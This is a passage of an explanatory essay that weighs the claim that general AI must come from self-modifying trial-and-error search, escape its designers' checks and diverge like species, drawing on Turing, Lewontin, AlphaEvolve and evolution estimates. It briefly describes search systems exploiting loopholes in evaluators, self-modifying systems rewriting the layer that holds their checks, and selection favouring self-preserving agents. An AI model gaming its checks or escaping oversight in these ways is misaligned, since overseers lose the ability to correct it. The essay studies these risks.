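# Evolution, trial and error, and the limits of error checking in building artificial general intelligence

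## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Some people argue that no designer could ever write such a system down. They think it has to come from trial and error, which means producing candidates, testing them and keeping the better ones, and that it has to keep upgrading itself as it runs. They usually also warn that the designers' tests and debugging could not hold such systems to their intended behaviour, and that the systems would split into diverging variants, much as living things have split into species.

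A forum essay on AI risk, *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, summarizes the reasoning. An AI that works without people must cope with a messy, changing world, so its code must keep changing too. The code produces actions, the actions have effects, noise distorts those effects, and some of them come back as inputs that change the code again. With each round, the system's course becomes harder to predict in any concrete way. A related theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, goes much further. It holds that AGI would gradually change under strong evolutionary pressure towards expanding itself, that self-sufficient machine ecosystems would in the long run make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that the only safe course is not to build AGI. This conclusion depends on several different claims all being true.

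### Three separate claims

The search claim is that capable AI must come from open-ended search combined with self-modification. Open-ended search keeps producing new and learnable things and has no final target. Self-modification means that a system makes lasting changes to its own code, weights, memory or tools.

The checking claim is that no check the designers prepare could keep such a system within the behaviour they intended. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a system or its behaviour.

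The divergence claim is that lineages of copied systems would grow more different from one another, as species do. A lineage is a system together with its ancestors and descendants.

Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false, but they often appear together for understandable reasons. If nobody designed the insides of a system, there is no blueprint to check it against. If the system rewrites itself, earlier tests were run on a version that no longer exists.

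Suppose researchers find a general system only after discarding millions of candidates, and no shorter route existed. They then prevent it from changing, let it only propose mathematical proofs, and use a small program to verify every step of each proof. All users run the same file. In this case, the search claim is true, the check works, and there are no variants that could diverge.

For the checking claim alone there is a real example, from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. No search produced this program and it left no descendants, yet somebody testing it from outside would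 learn next to nothing about the untested inputs. (Turing could read his own code, of course. His example defeats testing from outside, and leaves other kinds of check standing.)

The operating system Unix split into different versions even though programmers wrote it by hand and could test and repair it in the usual way. Universities and companies each adapted their copies to their own machines, and the copies drifted apart until a program written for one often needed changes to run on another.

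### What checking means in ordinary software

Checking starts from a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. A bug is a fault that makes the program violate its specification. A test pairs an input with the answer the programmer expects. For example, a program that returns the number of days in a month should return 29 for February 2024. A runtime rule is a condition that the program enforces while it runs, such as a requirement that the month number be from 1 to 12.

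Debugging begins when a test fails. Suppose a program returns 29 for the number of days in February 1900, when the right answer is 28. The programmer finds the cause (the code treats every fourth year as a leap year and ignores the exception for most century years), fixes it, and runs all the tests again in case the fix broke something else. Most programs go through many such rounds before release, which is why finished software looks much more reliable than software in development.

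All of this depends on somebody knowing the right answer beforehand. The programmer can call 29 a bug because the calendar shows that it is wrong. Without a known answer, the programmer can't tell whether a surprising output is an error. The claim about checking is therefore strongest for open-ended search, which is worth running largely because it produces behaviour that nobody foresaw. Nobody has written down an expected answer for such behaviour. A self-modifying system is harder still to check because it may change again after the repair, so every version has to be tested from the start.

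Still, forbidding something takes less knowledge than specifying everything. A designer can write a rule against sending files off the machine without being able to describe a good scientific idea in advance. The checking claim therefore holds only if partial specifications also fail, which does not follow from the missing blueprint alone.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Most present AI systems are neural networks, and their behaviour sits in numbers called weights, which no programmer writes. A training program sets them through a long series of small corrections. It gives the network an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight *w*, with loss *L* and a small step size *η*, the rule is

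new *w* = *w* − *η* × (d*L*/d*w*).

A toy network with one weight shows the arithmetic. The network multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 3. For the input 2, the right answer is 10, but the network outputs 6. The loss is the squared error, 16, and its slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles near 5, a value no programmer entered. Large language models learn by the same principle with billions of weights.

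Engineers can debug the training program line by line because it is ordinary software. But the trained weights have no line for handling February, so when the network goes wrong there is usually no single place to repair. Engineers can train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, but that changes many weights at once and may disrupt behaviour that was fine before.

Whether such training counts as trial and error depends on how broadly the phrase is defined. It differs from evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of candidates, copies them with changes, and selects among them by a score. Weight training normally works on one network and calculates which way to adjust its weights. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) introduces its experiments with a similar distinction from biology, between evolution, which changes inherited structure across generations, and learning,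 which changes behaviour within one organism's life.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) classes current machine-learning algorithms as learning within a lifetime. In its account, the counterpart to evolution is mainly ordinary research, in which scientists, engineers and students try new designs, publish them and share code. A great deal of trial and error has therefore already gone into present AI, but people with theories and hunches chose most of the trials. Anyone making the search claim needs to specify whether this kind of search counts in its favour. If it does, the claim is much easier to accept and much less alarming.

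### What natural selection requires

The divergence claim borrows from biology, where the usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Natural selection changes a population when three conditions hold:

- Variation: individuals differ in their form, workings or behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. Fitness is whatever decides how many descendants a variant gets.
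- Inheritance: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

Lewontin stressed that this requires few assumptions. The list doesn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. Nor does the list require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

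Evolution does not require anything resembling intelligence. Lewontin described experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues with bare RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information. They supplied the building blocks of RNA, an enzyme that copies it, and a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under certain conditions the mutants multiplied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. Without the chemical, both the original and the mutant doubled every minute. With it, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one molecule of each would yield about 1,000 copies of the original and about 1.5 million of the mutant after 41 minutes. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and a change of environment can create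 or remove an advantage.

Philosophers of biology have argued over the exact wording of Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, described the 1970 list as perhaps the most commonly cited summary and offered two new formulations for different purposes. Lewontin made a stronger claim in 1985, calling the three conditions necessary and sufficient in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. The chapter treats his summary as a conditional statement that if a population meets the conditions, evolution follows. Whether a given population meets them is a separate question of fact.

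AI systems may well meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to AI agents, which differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers can adapt new agents from earlier versions, and the more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving agents are more likely to replace the others. But the same table lists car designs and legal systems as meeting the conditions too. Car designs vary, borrow from their predecessors and sell in different numbers, and engineers still crash-test them. Meeting the conditions therefore does nothing by itself to establish the claim about error checking.

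It does not quite establish the divergence claim either. Selection can also make a population more uniform, as when one fast-copying RNA took over a whole mixture. To diverge, lineages need different conditions or some barrier that stops one type from replacing the rest. They also need fairly faithful copying. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) points out that variation drives change, but that too much of it prevents changes from accumulating. A system that completely rewrote itself at every step might pass on too little for selection to work with.

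### Where the ideas came from

Turing's 1950 paper contains an early version of much of this. He doubted that a machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage to converse competently with a human. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day could write such a program in fifty years, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simple child machine and educating it, trying one design, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another.

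Turing drew the comparison with evolution himself. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and natural selection corresponds to the "judgment of the experimenter". He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it, instead of waiting for a lucky accident. Turing preferred search because it took less work. The search claim is much stronger than anything he wrote, because he did not think writing the program by hand was impossible.

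Turing took a middle position on checking. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be very largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but could still predict its behavior to some extent. He also asked how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever its history. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold temporarily, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. If designers can keep a fixed layer above the part that learns, they can put their checks there. How well this works depends largely on whether a self-modifying system can rewrite that layer too.

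Starting in 1960, the American engineer Lawrence Fogel turned the evolutionary comparison into a working method. He evolved finite-state machines, small tables that specify what to output and which state to enter next for each internal state and incoming symbol. A machine scored higher if it predicted the next symbol in a sequence more accurately, and he made new machines by randomly changing existing ones. Fogel, Owens and Walsh described the approach in their 1966 book, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*. People still chose how to score the machines, and the machines had no part in designing their successors.

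The British statistician I. J. Good supplied that last idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes Good's argument beside a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. But Good's argument does not depend on evolution, because a machine that understood its own design could improve it by deliberate engineering, without a population or random changes.

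Yampolskiy distinguished software that gets better at a task from software that also gets better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example of the second kind. He also reported a version of the search claim from the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who held that a self-programming system must proceed by experiment because proving each change correct is intractable. Experimental systems now exist, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists it among attempts to apply cycles of generating, evaluating and retaining to AI agents themselves. Some biologists also support the divergence claim, and in *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

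The first questions are about search. How does trial and error find a working program at all, does general intelligence have to come that way, and what do systems that rewrite themselves actually change? The next are about checking. What can tests show about a system that keeps changing, what can and can't a mathematical proof guarantee, and what happens when the search finds a way to satisfy the check without doing what its designers wanted? The last are about descendants. Do faults pass from one version to the next, would variants diverge, and would selection act on them as it acts on organisms? We need those answers to judge how much of the original position the arguments and evidence support.

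## Trial and error as a way of finding programs

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates that may be no better than random. In each round, it makes new candidates by changing part of one parent or combining parts of two (variation), scores them, and keeps the best as parents for the next round (selection). It stops when a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out. The method doesn't require a theory of why one candidate is better than another, as long as there is a way to tell which is better.

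### A target of 100 bits

Suppose a program must find one particular string of 100 zeros and ones. There are 2^100 such strings, about 1.3 × 10^30, and blind guessing needs that many tries on average. At a billion guesses a second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

The smallest evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one child, and *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives it in four lines. The algorithm starts with a random string of bits and copies it, flipping each bit with a probability of 1 in 100. If the child scores at least as well as the parent, it replaces the parent, and the copying repeats. In this example, the score is the number of correct bits.

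A random string has about 50 wrong bits. When *s* bits are wrong, the chance that a child corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is at least *s*/(*e* × 100), where *e* is about 2.718. With 50 wrong bits that is roughly 1 in 5, and with a single wrong bit left it is about 1 in 270, so the last few corrections take much of the time. For a string of *n* bits the waits add up to roughly *e* × *n* × ln *n*, which is 1,250 tries for 100 bits. (That is only the leading term. The fuller formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) comes to about 1,070.)

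Without partial credit, the target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. All wrong strings tie, so every child replaces its parent and the search wanders at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites a precise analysis of this case, which puts the expected time at about 1.58 × 2^*n* tries. This is slower than blind guessing because in about 37% of tries no bit flips and the algorithm tests the same string again.

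So the same loop takes about a thousand tries or about 10^30, depending on the score. Someone who knows that the score counts correct bits can do better than evolution by flipping each bit in turn and keeping the flips that help, which takes at most 101 tries. The evolutionary algorithm is useful when nobody understands the score that well. But the score still has to show which failures are closer to success, and in this example whoever wrote it already had the answer. In real uses, people need some way to measure partial success at a problem they can't yet solve. That is easy for packing circles into a square, where a program can add up the radii, and hard for judging a new scientific theory.

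### From random changes to sensible edits

Richard Friedberg tried something like this on computer programs at IBM in 1958. He simulated a very simple computer whose programs had 64 instructions. A learning routine swapped instructions in and out, partly at random, and gave credit to those present in successful runs. The tasks were tiny, such as copying one bit from an input position to an output position. Marvin Minsky wrote in a 1961 review that the machine did learn some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Later versions, which started with some useful instructions in place, were only a little worse than chance.

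Code is hard to improve by blind mutation. If one random character changes in a program that returns the number of days in a month, the program will probably either fail to run or behave as before. A useful line often does nothing until several other lines are also right. Most near misses therefore score no better than nonsense, so the search is close to the 100-bit problem without partial credit.

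One remedy was to change the kind of mutation. Genetic programming, which the American computer scientist John Koza did much to develop from the late 1980s, exchanges whole sub-expressions between programs, so the new programs at least run. This worked for some problems, including finding formulas that fit data. But people had to write the rules for changing programs by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field.

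Large language models offered a different source of changes. A model trained on a great deal of human code can read a program and suggest edits a programmer might try, such as a better starting point for a search or a faster routine for an inner loop. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) write in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the resulting mutations are "not random character flips". Similarly, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that older self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models greatly shrink the set of changes worth considering.

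The new mutations work because the models have learned from decades of deliberate human programming. Trial and error on code became practical when it stopped being blind, and it now draws heavily on human design. This complicates the claim that designers cannot write general intelligence down.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, with markers around the parts that may change. The user also supplies an evaluator, usually a Python function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers. Background material such as equations or papers is optional. Each cycle then goes as follows:

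1. A controller draws a parent program from a database, together with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with an edit, giving the passage to replace and the new text.
4. The controller applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the child.
5. The child goes into the database with its score.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one to contribute occasional better ideas. The evaluator can work in stages, starting with tests that need little computing and running more demanding ones only on candidates that pass. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of hundreds of lines using thousands of samples from its language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions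 of samples. Because AlphaEvolve needs so few samples, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single candidate.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method uses 64, and the German mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, uses 49. Procedures with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices, where the saving would matter. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, often by very little. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

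The engineering results are easier to value. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. A better way of splitting up matrix multiplications made a routine used to train Gemini 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%.

An engineer can also read and check the scheduling rule, which is a formula of a few lines. Novikov and colleagues say that Google preferred it to a neural network partly because it was easier to interpret, debug and predict. The formula only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but doesn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. Searching for a program can therefore produce one that people understand, and designers can confine it to a narrow role. It is much less clear whether that would work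 for a generally intelligent system, since nobody expects one to fit in a few lines.

The method has since spread. According to Google DeepMind's own figures in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, the system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The company made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Open-source counterparts include *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

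### How much of this is evolution?

People do much of the work outside the loop, such as choosing the evaluator and giving hints. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results. One problem asked for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting touching pairs would have scored a near miss the same as a wide gap. A score based on the distances between cylinders gave partial credit for getting closer, and it made the search faster and more successful. On another problem, about sets of points in a finite geometry, AlphaEvolve stayed well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was achievable, without explaining how to achieve it. It then improved at once and eventually reached that size.

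They estimate that preparation usually takes no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Both can be true if people can set up a first evaluator quickly but need much longer to find the right one. Either way, people design the evaluator, and the system sometimes exploited loopholes in a poor one.

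Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether the evolutionary machinery was needed. They tested three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method $20 per problem. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. The second asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The third generated programs in rounds and showed the model earlier programs that had run, chosen at random regardless of score. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six.

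On a problem where the aim was to lower a bound, changing the formulation helped more than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve and the three cheaper methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and each of their three methods reached 0.3482.

This doesn't show that selection is useless. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, and on the 11-dimensional sphere problem the three cheap methods reached only 402 to 438 spheres, against AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the gap is hard to interpret. When Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both tasks they tested. Generating and testing many programs seems to be powerful, and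 building new programs from the best ones seems to help on some problems but add little on others.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on 16 tasks and classified every edit. The most common kind adjusted numerical constants. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise the score but were less common. In the typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The winning program was a median of six generations from the start on the mathematical tasks and four on the competitive programming tasks.

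Pelleriti and colleagues then took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used an ordinary optimization routine to tune the constants, with only 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 cases the tuned program equalled or beat the best one from the entire run. So on these tasks much of the later evolution amounted to adjusting numbers, which a standard tool did as well with less computation. They still found real structural improvements, mostly early in the runs, but a high final score is weak evidence that evolution has invented something.

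### Gradient training and reinforcement learning

Evolutionary search uses the score only to decide which candidates to copy, while gradient training calculates which direction to change each weight. Gradient training has a large advantage when there are billions of weights, because a single score per candidate gives little guidance about which weights to change. Evolutionary search can be the better choice when there is no useful gradient, as with program text, because a line of code can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

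Reinforcement learning is also trial and error, but the trials are the actions of a single system. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose a network with one weight *w* chooses option A with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*)). It starts at *w* = 0, where *p* is 0.5, chooses A, and earns a reward of 1. A common rule increases *w* by the step size times the reward times the slope of ln *p*, which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, *w* becomes 0.5 and *p* rises to 0.62. A reward of 0 would not have changed *w*.

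| Method | What it tries | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training on examples | One network's answers, compared with known right ones | Every weight, in a calculated direction |
| Reinforcement learning | One system's own actions or answers | The system, so that rewarded actions become more likely |
| Evolutionary search | Many separate candidates | Which candidates get copied |

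In practice, people combine these methods. Gradient descent and reinforcement learning are used to train the language models that then generate mutations for evolutionary search. For the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication procedures. AI developers already rely on trial and error in all of these senses, but only evolutionary search has the population of copied variants needed for the comparison with living things.

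### Searching without a fixed goal

A helpful score can also mislead. Suppose a robot is in a maze with the goal straight ahead, behind a wall. The path forward leads to a dead end 10 steps from the goal in a straight line. The correct route starts by turning away from the goal, and its first corner is 80 steps from it. If the score rewards ending up close to the goal, the search selects robots that run into the dead end. A robot that has just learned to turn the first corner has made progress, but it scores worse and leaves no descendants.

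Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, proposed dropping the goal from the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those before it. In the maze, they described a robot's behaviour by the point where it finished. Its novelty was the average distance from that point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, both current ones and earlier ones kept in an archive:

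novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ)/*k*.

With *k* = 3, a robot that stops in the crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its neighbours, scores 2. A robot that turns an unexplored corner and stops at distances of 20, 25 and 30 from its neighbours scores 25. Once many robots have turned that corner, doing so is no longer novel, and the search moves on to the next corner. Early discoveries act as stepping stones to later ones, even though nothing about them suggested that they led to the goal.

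In experiments published in 2011, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer simulated robots, with 40 runs for each method. Scoring robots by their distance to the goal solved the harder maze in 3 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. The maze's outer walls helped novelty search by limiting the number of new places a robot could reach. When the researchers opened the maze to the outside, novelty search rarely found the goal. They had also chosen how novelty search measured the difference between robots. If they had compared robots by the number of turns they made, a robot spinning on the spot could have counted as highly novel.

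Later methods also use both ideas. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into types and stores the best of each type, so a mediocre but unusual candidate survives as a possible parent. AlphaEvolve's database is partly based on it.

Novelty alone doesn't make a search open-ended, since a random-number generator never runs out of new strings. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a more demanding definition in a 2024 paper arguing that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things (designs, proofs, game strategies) and tries to predict later ones. Write *L*(*t*, *T*) for the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

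- Novelty: with *t* fixed, the error keeps growing further ahead. For any later item *T* there is a still later item *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: with *T* fixed, seeing more of the series reduces the error, so *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A clock fails on novelty. Television static fails on both counts, because later frames are no harder to predict than the first and watching for longer doesn't help. The history of mathematics plausibly meets both conditions when the observer is a human reader. Somebody who knew only the mathematics of 1800 would have found the mathematics of 1900 harder to foresee than the mathematics of 1850, and reading the work of the decades between would have helped. However, the result depends on the observer, and because the definition concerns an unending series, no finite record can settle whether a series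 meets it.

By this standard, a single AlphaEvolve run is probably not open-ended. It works on one problem with one evaluator, and it has little left to discover once the score stops rising. Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of present code evolution "confined" because the systems don't change how the problem is formulated, which is often the part most worth changing. Some newer systems can revise their own instructions. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent edits the code of an optimization method, while a second edits the instructions for both agents, including its own. The researchers still chose the problems and the scoring formula.

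## Whether general intelligence has to be found by trial and error

Trial and error can find useful programs. The search claim is that general intelligence has to be found this way, which could mean that no other method is logically possible, or that other methods are possible in principle but only trial and error would work in practice. Someone might also mean only that trial and error is one of several workable methods. The warning about uncheckable AI depends on at least the practical version, because if a safer method worked, developers could use it.

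Trial and error is not logically necessary for finding general intelligence. A program is a finite string of symbols, so a programmer could in principle type, without searching, any string that a search could find. This is absurdly unlikely for a network with billions of weights, but that is a practical difficulty.

The practical version is harder to judge, partly because it depends on whether researchers' own experiments count as trial and error.

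### Does the search need true randomness?

A stricter version of the claim is that the trials must be truly random, as radioactive decay seems to be. Suppose a search uses truly random numbers and finds a generally intelligent program. If someone records every random number it used, along with any other outside input, they can run the search again from the recording. The second run contains no randomness, but it makes the same changes in the same order and finds the same program, so true randomness can't be necessary.

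In practice nobody needs the recording, because evolutionary algorithms normally take their random numbers from a generator. It calculates them from a starting number and produces the same sequence whenever it starts from that number.

Randomness alone achieves little, as the example of the 100-bit target without partial credit showed. A search needs trials varied enough to include an improvement, and a way to recognise it. With partial credit, flipping each bit in turn found the target without any random mutation.

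### The existence proof from evolution

The usual argument for search is that it has already worked once. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, discuss versions of it by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. In 1976 Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably do it too before long. Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps:

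1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Another version replaces steps 3 and 4 with the assumption that computers will soon be fast enough to run evolutionary search with as much selection as occurred in nature.

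Both versions show at most that search can work. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, it doesn't follow that search is the only way or the easiest. Moravec's own comparison suggests otherwise, since evolution produced wings but people designed the first aeroplane. When Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, wrote that "AI is very like evolution", he meant that researchers should try different approaches and see which ones work, as in ordinary experimental engineering.

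Others expected more from deliberate programming. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), JMC, probably the AI pioneer John McCarthy, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if programmed well enough.

The weakest step in the argument is step 2. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on most planets. This is an observation selection effect. Nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence failed to evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't by itself show that it evolves easily.

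How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

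Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist in such a case. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many people, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels this out, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

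The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable, since it can overwhelm almost any amount of contrary evidence. If the comparison covers only evolved intelligent beings, the Self-Sampling Assumption doesn't indicate whether intelligence evolves easily or with difficulty, so the answer depends on other evidence.

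Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever along separate lines. The evolution of fairly clever animals from early nervous systems therefore probably wasn't a fluke. But all of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. We also know of no other lineage that reached human-level intelligence.

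The timing of human evolution also gives evidence about how many hard steps it involved, where a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps within the habitable period *T*, the share that finish by some earlier time *t* is roughly (*t*/*T*)^*n*. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. With one hard step, 80% of the successful planets would have finished that early. With seven, the share is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson, and with twenty it is about 1%. A few hard steps would therefore fit the evidence, but hundreds would not.

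Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not cripple the evolutionary argument. The effect is still a problem for anyone who believes that search is the only route to general intelligence. If human intelligence was a fluke, searching for it again is hopeless. If it was fairly easy to find, designers have some reason to hope that they can find it too.

### What a rerun would cost

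Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution. There are about 10^19 insects alive. Giving each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons, and they raised this to 10^25 to cover other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of its activity. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life, so the total is

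10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second,

kept up for a year. Their range for different neuron models is 10^31 to 10^44. (The cheapest models they mention come to about 10^34 by this multiplication, so the lower end is hard to reproduce.)

In a 2020 draft report on forecasting advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution since the first neurons took about 10^41 operations in total. This is less than the total from 10^37 operations per second for a year, which is about 3 × 10^44. Even so, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, at 10^16 operations per second, would have needed about 3 × 10^17 years to perform 10^41 operations. A machine a million times as fast would still need about 300 billion years.

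Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers* quotes a 2018 paper in which Yampolskiy asked why nobody evolves software. Treating the copying of DNA as the unit of computation, he estimated the biosphere's potential computing power at about 10^22 times that of Tianhe-2, a leading Chinese supercomputer. He also reviewed the results of evolutionary computing and found a "complete absence of success in evolving nontrivial software from scratch and without human assistance". AlphaEvolve doesn't contradict that finding, because its mutations come from a model trained on human code and people write its evaluators.

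A computer search for intelligence could avoid some of evolution's waste. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of its selection went to things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers can also skip the chemistry of cells, because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings in computation might be worth 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. They doubt that the savings would be enough to make simulating evolution practical. Their figures also cover only brains, so simulating the world the animals live in would take additional computation.

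These estimates rule out simply rerunning evolution, which nobody is seriously proposing. They also create a problem for the practical version of the search claim, because its defenders have to allow large shortcuts, and every shortcut that works is a piece of human understanding about how to make intelligence.

### Parts that nobody can list in advance

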